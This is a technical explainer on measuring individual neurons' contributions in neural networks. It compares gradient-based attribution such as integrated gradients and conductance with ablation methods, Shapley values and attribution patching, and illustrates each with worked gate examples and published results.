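The output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With both neurons on, s is 2 and a small change in either neuron doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives each neuron a contribution of 0, although the output is 1. Researchers call this problem saturation.

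The AND gate's output is y = h₁ × h₂, so each neuron's gradient equals the other neuron's activation. When both activations are 1, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient gives a contribution of 1. The two contributions add up to 2, twice the actual output.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that a single neuron with a threshold ahead of it can cause a similar overshoot. If y = ReLU(h − 1) and h is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the method gives 1.1. (Their own example puts the activation just below the threshold, where the gradient is actually zero.)

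### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. They designed it for inputs, such as the pixels of an image. One starts from a baseline image, often a black one, moves in a straight line towards the actual image, and measures the gradients along the way. The contribution of pixel i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient:

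IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα,

with the gradient measured at x′ + α(x − x′). At α = 0 the network sees the baseline, at α = 1 it sees the actual image, and at α = 0.5 it sees a half-bright version.

For example, suppose a network has one input and computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but between 0 and 2 it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives a contribution of 1, which is how much the output rose.

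Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by listing properties any such method should have, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. One property is sensitivity. If the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero contribution. Plain gradients violate this in the example above. Another property is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output on every input must receive the same attributions. DeepLIFT, a faster method that replaces gradients with differences between the input and the baseline, violates implementation invariance because the chain rule does not hold for such differences.

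### From the input to a hidden layer

One way to extend integrated gradients to hidden neurons is to treat the layer as if it were the input to the rest of the network. The path is then a straight line from the baseline activations to the actual ones:

cⱼ = (hⱼ − hⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hⱼ dα,

with the gradient measured at h′ + α(h − h′). This section calls it the straight-path method.

Dhamdhere and colleagues took another route, which they called conductance. They kept the straight line between the two images and let the hidden layer follow. By the chain rule, a pixel's effect on the output is a sum over the neurons in the layer, with one term for the effect through each neuron. The part of pixel i's contribution that passes through neuron j is

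cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

These numbers form a table with a row for every pixel and a column for every neuron. The sum of each row is that pixel's integrated gradient, and the sum of each column is that neuron's conductance.

One can also sum a neuron's contribution over only the pixels in part of an image. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons in a convolutional layer by their contributions from the area around the right-hand light and set the top 1 per cent to zero. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the highlighted pixels moved to the left-hand light. When they instead zeroed the top 1 per cent by ordinary conductance, confidence fell to 0.939 and the highlighted pixels scattered. In this photograph, the method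 therefore found neurons tied to one of the two lights.

Filling in the whole table is slow because it requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is unnecessary if one only wants the column totals. On the straight line between the images, xᵢ changes at the constant rate dxᵢ/dα = xᵢ − xᵢ′. Putting this into the formula and moving the sum over pixels inside the integral gives

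cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) × [Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dα)] dα.

By the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is dhⱼ/dα, the rate at which neuron j changes as the image moves away from the baseline. So

cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα.

Conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow as the input changes from a baseline to the image. To compute it, one changes the input in small steps, multiplies the output's gradient with respect to each neuron by the change in that neuron's activation since the last step, and adds up the products. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole layer.

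Melander and colleagues use this formula as the standard contribution measure in CODEC. They credit it to a 2019 study of a retina model by Tanaka and colleagues, but it is the same as conductance, which dates from 2018. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the formula to a transformer that ranks search results. The paper explains that if the output stays the same over a stretch of the path, neurons that react there are not important to the decision.

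Multiplying activation by gradient gives the same result as the integral when the gradient ∂y/∂hⱼ is constant along the path. The gradient can then come out of the integral, leaving it multiplied by the total change in activation, hⱼ − hⱼ′. This requires the network after the layer to behave linearly along the path, but the network before the layer can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

### Why the contributions add up

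A great advantage of conductance is additive completeness, meaning that a layer's contributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. The proof takes one line:

Σⱼ cⱼ = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ (∂y/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ (dy/dα) dα = y(x) − y(x′).

The second step uses the chain rule again, because the output's rate of change is the sum of its changes through all the neurons. The last step adds up all the small changes in y from one end of the path to the other. A ReLU has no gradient at its kink, but this doesn't affect the result if the path only crosses such points without staying on them.

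The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, so the straight-path method is also complete, as long as it starts from the baseline's activations. But the proof assumes that the input affects the output only through the chosen layer. In a transformer, information also flows around each feed-forward block in the running sum, so the contributions of that block's neurons generally don't add up to the whole change, as Melander and colleagues acknowledge.

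In a convolutional network, completeness lets researchers add up a channel's contributions across all image positions and interpret the total as the channel's share of the output, which they can't do with the sum of its activations.

### Two complete methods can disagree

Completeness determines the sum of the neurons' contributions, but not how that sum is divided among them. To compare the methods on the gates, suppose that both hidden neurons depend on a single input x, with h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and that x moves from 0 to 1. Both neurons still start at 0 and end at 1, but h₂ is smaller than h₁ in between. For example, when x is 0.5, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0.25.

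On the AND gate, the straight-path method moves both neurons together. The gradient for each is the other's activation, α, which averages 1/2, so each contributes 1/2. For conductance, the contributions are

c₁ = ∫₀¹ α² × 1 dα = 1/3 and c₂ = ∫₀¹ α × 2α dα = 2/3.

The neuron h₂ contributes more because it does most of its rising late, when h₁ is already high and multiplies its effect.

On the OR gate, the straight-path method again gives 1/2 and 1/2, because the gradients are 1 until the halfway point, where s reaches 1, and zero afterwards. Under conductance, the output stops rising when x + x² = 1, at x ≈ 0.62, so the contributions are the values the neurons have reached by then, 0.62 for h₁ and only 0.38 for h₂. The neuron that rises earlier gets the larger contribution, which reverses the order on the AND gate.

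| Method | OR: h₁ and h₂ | OR: sum | AND: h₁ and h₂ | AND: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Straight path | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 0.62 and 0.38 | 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.62 and 0.62 | 1.24 | 1/3 and 1/2 | 5/6 |

One can argue for either of the complete methods. The two neurons play the same role in the gate and have the same values at both ends, so it seems fair to give them equal contributions, as the straight-path method does. But that method relies on combinations such as h₁ = h₂ = 1/2, which the network cannot produce from any input, since h₂ is always the square of h₁. Conductance uses only activations that some input really produces. (Those inputs may be odd themselves, like a photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness.)

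Conductance can also give a nonzero contribution to a neuron that is off at both ends of the path. If h₂ in the AND gate is x(1 − x) instead, it starts at 0, rises to 1/4 and returns to 0. The output is 0 at both ends, but the conductances are 1/6 for h₁ and −1/6 for h₂. h₂ rises while h₁ is low and falls while h₁ is high, so the fall lowers the output by more than the rise increases it. The straight-path method would give both neurons zero.

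Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods could satisfy a certain set of the listed properties, citing a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because it assumes that an extra demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a neuron can lower a logit. They restored the result by adding the condition that if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline to its actual value, no input may receive a negative contribution. The restored theorem covers paths on which no variable reverses direction, and averages over such paths. The path behind conductance may not be one of them, as the neuron that rises and falls shows.

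### IG-inputs and IG-activations

Recent work on language models mostly uses two other variants, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from conductance.

IG-inputs, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows the same path as conductance but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the neuron's total change afterwards:

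cⱼ = (hⱼ − hⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hⱼ dα,

with the gradient measured at the input x′ + α(x − x′). Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified path integral, because it ignores where on the path the neuron does its changing. If the neuron changes at a steady rate, the result equals conductance. On the gates, h₁ changes steadily and receives the same value from both methods, while h₂ does not. The sums of 5/6 and 1.24 show that IG-inputs is not complete.

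IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues, changes the hidden activations while keeping the input fixed. If the whole layer changes together, this is the straight-path method. Arora and colleagues, however, write the formula with only one neuron changing. Taken literally, the integral would exactly equal the change in output from setting that neuron to its baseline. Their experiments use only 10 backward passes, far too few to treat each neuron separately, so they presumably change many neurons at once. The term "integrated gradients" alone therefore doesn't identify which of these calculations a study used.

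Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of these methods, but note that recent benchmarks leave it out.

### Do the estimates predict the effect of removing a neuron?

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with the effect of removing channels. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and a GoogLeNet classifier, found the 10 channels with the highest conductance for each photograph, and removed them one at a time. They then did the same for each of the other measures. The drop in the top logit had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence, and 0.07 with activation alone. Internal influence is an earlier measure that averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by the change in the neuron's activation.

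The cruder method did better, but the researchers had warned that this test would favour it. Removing one channel leaves all the others at their actual values, and activation times gradient measures the slope at those same values. On both gates, activation times gradient exactly matches the effect of removing one neuron. Each correlation also covers only the channels that its own measure ranked highest, so the methods were tested on different sets of channels, and the results don't show how they compare on the rest of the network.

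A second test used each measure to pick a few channels, then trained a new classifier on those channels alone to tell five classes apart. With 5 channels, the classifier's average accuracy was 68.9 per cent for channels picked by conductance, 56.9 per cent for activation times gradient and 46.5 per cent for activation. With 20 channels, the figures were 87.8, 84.4 and 60.5 per cent. Conductance gave the highest accuracy both times, but the new classifier is in effect a probe, so its accuracy can't show that the original network relies on those channels.

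Shrikumar and colleagues tested the estimates on a network for handwritten digits by removing many neurons at once. They set the 10 per cent of a layer's neurons that differed most from their baselines to those baselines, then compared the change in output with the sum of the estimated contributions. Completeness guarantees an exact match only when the entire layer is removed. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for activation times gradient, and in the second it was 255.5 and 255.3. DeepLIFT's errors were lower, at 422.2 and 145.7. The researchers warn that activation times gradient may not do as well elsewhere, because of saturation. Still, neither study shows that the more elaborate integral predicts the effect of removal better, and the main arguments for it are the saturation problem and completeness.

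### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output score close to zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. A low score alone is not enough. One could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", but with that photograph as the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect the alterations.

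With a black baseline, a black pixel has an integrated gradient of zero because it does not differ from the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get zero even if the network recognises the bird by its colour. A hidden neuron that responds to black plumage might still get a nonzero score, since its activation can change when other pixels do. But if a hidden neuron is equally active on the baseline and the bird image, the straight-path method gives it zero as well.

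Some researchers average the results over many baselines, such as random training images. The contributions then add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines. For language models, researchers can also choose a baseline that isolates a single property. Arora and colleagues compare "The parents" with "The parent" to find neurons involved in choosing between "are" and "is". This comparison excludes everything the two phrases share. When no such pair is available, they use zero activations as the baseline, and the contributions then cover all of the neurons' effects on the output, including those unrelated to grammatical number.

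An early attempt to base attribution on causal theory avoided a single baseline altogether. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treated a network as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its causes. They defined the effect of setting input xᵢ to a value a as

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline,

where E is the average over the other inputs, and the baseline is the average of the same quantity over all the values that xᵢ could take. To avoid running the network on huge numbers of inputs, they approximated the average from the network's output and second derivatives at the mean input, together with the covariances of the inputs. Their method says nothing about hidden neurons, because they substituted the hidden layers away and kept only inputs and outputs. They also saw no need for the effects to add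 up to the change in output.

Their objection to integrated gradients was that one input's contribution depends on the others. For example, if y = a × b and the baseline is (2, 2), the contribution of a is about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100), although a has the same value and baseline in both cases. They call this misleading. Whether or not a path integral should be called causal, the difference seems reasonable, because raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. Their own measure averages over b, so the effect of a is the same in both cases. It measures the effect of a across inputs in general, while integrated gradients measures its contribution for a particular input.

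### Choosing an output

A neuron's contribution also depends on which number counts as the output. Most studies use a logit instead of a probability, because a probability close to 1 can barely rise, so its gradients are small. But a single logit can also mislead. If a neuron adds 3 to the logits for both "is" and "are", it doesn't affect the choice between them. A logit difference, such as "are" minus "is", removes this shared contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues did something similar for ten digits by subtracting a neuron's average contribution over all the classes from its contribution to each one.

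With a fixed baseline and path, a neuron's contribution to the difference between two logits is its contribution to the first minus its contribution to the second. This subtraction doesn't work for entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, so one has to compute contributions to entropy separately. A positive contribution to entropy means that the neuron makes the network less certain.

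Melander and colleagues needed a single output per image because storing the contribution of each of 512 channels to each of 1,000 logits for 50,000 images would take 25.6 billion numbers for one layer. They chose the highest logit on each image, so a channel's contribution may be to the "panda" logit on one image and the "violin" logit on the next. They also tried the sum of the top few logits, the entropy, and the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Contributions to the gap were about as sparse as contributions to the highest logit, meaning that a small share of the channels accounted for most of the total in both cases.

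### Steps and computing time

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the true change in output, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum with the true change and add steps if the two are too far apart.

For the AND gate, measuring the gradient at the end of each of 10 steps gives conductances of 0.385 and 0.715, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the sum is 1.01, but 10 steps are already enough to rank the neurons correctly. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in accuracy between 10 and 100 steps in their digit network, although 100 steps took nearly twice as long.

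Melander and colleagues use 10 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Computing contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took 293 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, or 4.1 hours for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. A variant of activation times gradient that normalises the gradients took 93 milliseconds per image, or 1.3 hours. Ten steps should take about ten times as long as one, so the threefold difference suggests that much of the time went on work that doesn't depend on the number of steps, such as loading images and saving results. The difference was close to tenfold on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, where a text of 128 tokens took about 8 seconds with the 10-step method and 0.72 seconds with the variant. Arora and colleagues avoid the extra passes with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through a version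 of the model whose nonlinear parts are replaced with linear ones.

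## What does switching neurons off show?

A contribution calculated from gradients estimates a neuron's effect. Ablation tests the effect directly by switching the neuron off and running the network again. It doesn't require choosing a path or assuming that the network behaves linearly, but the result depends on what value replaces the neuron's activation and which other neurons are off at the same time. The rest of the network can also compensate for the missing neuron, so an important neuron may seem to have no effect.

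### What to put in the neuron's place

An experimenter can't simply leave a neuron out, because later neurons still multiply whatever number they receive, even if it is zero. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that ablation pushes the network's activations away from their usual range rather than removing a component. Researchers use several replacement values, and the choice affects what the experiment measures about the neuron.

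| Ablation | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the neuron is silent? |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a set of inputs | Does the network need the neuron to vary around its average? |
| Resample | The neuron's activation on another input, picked at random | Does it matter which input the activation came from? |
| Counterfactual | The neuron's activation on a matched input that differs in one respect | Does the neuron pass on information about that difference? |
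| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How much does the network lose without the neuron's information about the input? |

Suppose someone tests the zebra network on striped images only. Unit A has activation 1 on all of them, so its mean is also 1 and mean ablation changes nothing. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 2. Both results are correct, because A adds 2 to the logit of every striped image but does not help the network tell striped images apart.

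### States the network never meets

A replacement value can also trigger computations that never happen in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation h is 4 on half of all images and 6 on the rest. The neuron feeds the output with a weight of 1. It also feeds a later unit that computes ReLU(3 − h) and has an output weight of 3. That unit outputs 0 on every real image, so the network's output is just h.

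On an image where h is 6, mean ablation sets h to 5 and lowers the output by 1. Zero ablation sets h to 0, which switches on the later unit. That unit takes the value 3 and adds 9, so the output rises from 6 to 9. Someone who tried only zero ablation would conclude that the neuron lowers the output.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean or a resampled value can also create activations the network would not normally produce, though the problem is milder. If a neuron is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, a value it never takes. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it may combine one neuron's activation from a zebra image with every other neuron's activation from a sofa image.

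Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or leaves it with a contradictory mixture that it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they search for the constant a that keeps the ablated network's outputs closest to the original ones on average:

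a* = argminₐ E[loss(output with h = a, original output)].

Li and Janson look for a*, the constant replacement that does the least damage, by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. They therefore attribute all the damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of a* to spoofing.

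Other ablation methods can do much more damage than optimal ablation. One test used GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". It ablated attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole MLP blocks. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 33 per cent of the damage from mean ablation, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 11 per cent of that from zero ablation. Optimal ablation also came closest to counterfactual ablation in how it ranked the components, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation, which here replaced the names with other names, avoids many contradictions, but researchers must construct matched inputs for every task.

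Optimal ablation measures the information a component carries about the input, so it ignores any constant amount the component adds on every input. On the striped images, the best replacement constant for unit A is 1, and the method therefore rates A as unimportant even though A supplies 2 points of the logit.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared ways of switching neurons off in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* and found that no single method did the least damage in every network. They switched off a random half of the neurons inside the attention layers. In the language model Mistral 7B, the accuracy of next-token predictions fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 when they set each neuron to its most common value, 49.7 when they used its mean and 48.0 when they used zero. When they replaced the neurons' values with activations from random or machine-written text,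 accuracy fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 per cent. In a vision transformer, the three constants gave nearly equal results. With 90 per cent of the neurons off in another language model, RoBERTa, setting them to zero reduced accuracy less than setting them to their most common values.

Most of these attention neurons have activations spread evenly around zero, so setting them to zero is a mild change. It may not be as mild for MLP neurons, because their nonlinear function favours positive values.

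### Redundancy and cooperation

Even with a good replacement value, removing one neuron at a time can mislead. The OR gate from the discussion of gradients outputs 1 if at least one of its two neurons is on, and the AND gate outputs 1 only if both are on. Suppose both neurons are on and a value of 0 means off.

On the OR gate, switching off h₁ leaves the output at 1 because h₂ is still on. Switching off only h₂ also changes nothing. Each neuron has an effect of 0, although together they produce the entire output. On the AND gate, switching off either neuron takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1 and the effects add up to 2. Single ablation misses redundant causes and double-counts causes that work together.

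Switching off neurons in pairs can reveal an effect that a backup neuron would otherwise hide, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, and a neuron may have more than one backup.

### The Shapley value

In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Applied to a network, the participants are the neurons, and V(S) is the output, or the accuracy, when only the neurons in the set S are on. The Shapley value of neuron i among n neurons is

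φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. The expression in square brackets is the change from switching on neuron i when the neurons in S are already on.

One can also start with all the neurons off and switch them on in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change when its turn comes. The gates have only two possible orders:

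| Order | OR: h₁ and h₂ | AND: h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, then h₂ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| h₂, then h₁ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

On the OR gate, the first neuron in the order gets all the credit, and on the AND gate, the last one does. Averaging over the orders gives each neuron a credit of 1/2 on both gates.

The values that Shapley's rule gives the listed neurons add up to the difference in output between the intact network and one with all those neurons off, so the rule has additive completeness. A neuron that never affects the output gets zero, and two interchangeable neurons get equal values. If the output is a sum of two scores, a neuron's value for the sum is the sum of its values for each score. Shapley's rule is the only one with all four properties.

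The price of this fairness is that the values no longer distinguish redundancy from cooperation, since both gates have the same result. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, acknowledge that individual contributions can't reveal such dependence and suggest analysing pairs of neurons. A simple measure for a pair is

V(both) − V(h₁ only) − V(h₂ only) + V(neither),

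which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND gate.

### Sampling the Shapley value

A layer of 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. Researchers instead switch the neurons off one after another in a random order and record the change at each step. Each order takes about 200 runs of the network and gives one measurement for every neuron. Researchers then average over many orders, and halving the error takes four times as many. Sampling 1,000 orders for the 256 "expert" blocks of Mixtral, a large language model, took Dixit and colleagues almost nine days on one graphics processor.

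Ghorbani and Zou (2020) say their *Neuron Shapley* was the first method to make the calculation practical for large image networks. They treated the filters of all the layers together as participants, used mean ablation, and took accuracy as V. To save time, they stopped following an order once accuracy fell below a threshold and gave the remaining filters zero for that order. They also stopped sampling any filter that was already clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster. On a network of 2,976 filters, the faster estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the slower ones.

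In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, so the network depends heavily on a few filters. But random filters are an easy baseline to beat, and we learn little about how the network recognises any one class from a filter that all the classes depend on.

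The first shortcut also affects how to read the values. Networks usually stop working long before all their filters are off, so the measured changes come mostly from early in each order, when the network is only lightly damaged.

### Neurons in a digit classifier

Dixit and colleagues call their version of the method Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis. In one experiment, they applied it to a network with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They trained the network without regularisation, with L1 regularisation and with L2 regularisation. L1 penalises the absolute size of each weight and tends to push many weights to nearly zero, while L2 penalises the square of each weight. They switched neurons off by setting them to zero and repeated each experiment ten times.

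The networks classified digits almost equally well with and without regularisation, all with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the regularised ones relied on fewer neurons. Removing the 40 neurons that contributed most to a regularised network's accuracy reduced it to chance, about 10 per cent for ten digits, while removing the other 160 did no harm. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 lowered accuracy only to about 50 per cent, and removing the other 160 lowered it slightly.

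To put a number on this spread, the researchers square each neuron's contribution, divide by the total so that the shares pᵢ add up to 1, and compute

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N,

where N is the number of neurons. If one neuron does everything, D is 0. If two out of four neurons share the work equally, D is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and if all four do, it is 1. The straight stroke of the digit 1 had the lowest D, and the digit 9 had the highest. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, also depended on similar neurons.

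These contributions can be used to test the common assumption that neurons with large weights matter most. In unregularised networks with up to about 50 neurons, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation rose in larger networks and was high under regularisation, especially L1. So weight size is a poor guide to a neuron's importance mainly in small, unregularised networks, where nearly every neuron is needed.

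The removals compare the top of the Shapley ranking with the bottom, not with the top of a ranking that takes less computation, such as one from single ablation. They therefore confirm that the Shapley values are meaningful, but not how much the extra computation improves the ranking. Dixit and colleagues also point to work by Fakhar and others on time-series models, in which later processing makes a neuron's activity differ from its causal contribution.

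### Learning contributions from random ablations

Shah and colleagues turn the problem into one of prediction. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), switches off a random selection of a network's components, records the output, and repeats this many times for the same image. It then fits the formula

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢkᵢ,

where kᵢ is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. The fitted weight wᵢ is the component's contribution. The formula leaves out all interaction between components, so whether it predicts anything is a question for experiment.

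The result depends on how many neurons are switched off at once. If each neuron is off half of the time, the fitted weights are all 1/2 in both the OR and AND gates, the same as the Shapley values. If each is off only a tenth of the time, both weights are 0.1 for the OR gate and 0.9 for the AND gate. In the OR gate, h₁ makes a difference only when h₂ is off, which happens in one run out of ten. Switching neurons off rarely therefore gives results close to those of single ablation, including weights that don't add up to the total change in output.

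For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Shah and colleagues set 5 per cent of the 22,720 filters (over 1,100) to zero at a time, and used 100,000 runs for each image. They measured the output as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. They then tested the formula on new random selections. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs. Adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of 0.34, and conductance also did badly.

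This comparison favours COAR, which was trained on the same kind of removals used in the test. Conductance wasn't designed to predict the effect of removing a thousand filters. But the gap between 0.65 and 0.34 is good evidence that the effects of single ablations don't sum to the effect of removing many filters at once. COAR still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

A more demanding test is whether the weights can be used to find a few filters that control a chosen behaviour. To make the network forget the class "chain-link fence", the researchers picked filters that contributed much more to that class than to others. Zeroing eight of them lowered accuracy on fences from 66 to 20 per cent and left overall accuracy intact. For a smaller network, they had added a blue square to half of the training images of aeroplanes, which caused the network to make errors when the square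 was added to other images. Zeroing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37 to 84 per cent. The weights had been fitted to random removals of hundreds or thousands of filters, but they evidently also hold some information about the effects of small, targeted removals.

### Self-repair

In the OR gate, the second neuron is already on when the first is switched off. In language models, later layers can also change what they do when an earlier layer is disabled. McGrath and colleagues found this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the drop in the predicted token's logit with the layer's direct effect.

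In most layers, removing the layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though removal also deprives later layers of input. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often raised the same token's logit by more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 points to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

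This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training, so dropout can't explain its ability to compensate for disabled parts. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would reward the ability to work around the damage.

Removing a whole layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. On some tokens the network overcompensated, so removing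 a helpful head improved the prediction. Because self-repair varies this much, no fixed correction can recover a head's original effect from the result of an ablation.

Part of the repair is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its running sum by a number S that measures the sum's overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the sum makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. When nothing else responds,

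change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head directly added 0.5. Switching the head off then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems to vanish, although no later neuron's activation has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. MLP blocks account for another part of it, through a small set of neurons that differs from prompt to prompt.

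The replacement value matters here too, because some self-repair is a side effect of the chosen ablation. For one head, chosen to show the effect clearly, the normalising number shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head contributed most under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation often raised the logit even when the head's own contribution had been positive.

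Shapley values reveal the contribution of a unit whose effect is hidden by self-repair, but they also give credit to a backup unit that contributed nothing. In the zebra network with the backup unit D, single ablation finds no effect for either A or D on a striped image. With A and D as the participants, each has a Shapley value of 1. A now gets credit, but D gets half the total even though it stays at 0 while A is on and adds nothing to the logit. The Shapley value includes what a unit would do in versions of the network where other units are switched off, while A's direct effect of 2 describes what happened in the intact network.

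### Gradient estimates of ablation

For a large language model, even ablating neurons one at a time can be too slow. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each token, and each ablation needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied attribution patching, a fast approximation to resample or counterfactual ablation. The method is activation times gradient with a second prompt as the baseline. It estimates the effect of every neuron using two forward passes and one backward pass.

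The paper focuses mainly on false negatives, the important neurons that the estimate misses. One cause is saturation, as in the OR gate, which mostly affects the internal parts of attention heads. Another is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect and its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is −1.0 and the effect through later layers is +0.9, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by only 10 per cent, giving +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of its true size. Self-repair makes such near-cancellations likely.

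To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that causes the cancellation reveals the neuron's effect. In a test on Pythia-12B, with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain paired with one about Beijing and China, the correction greatly improved the ranking of the three most underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different routes through later layers.

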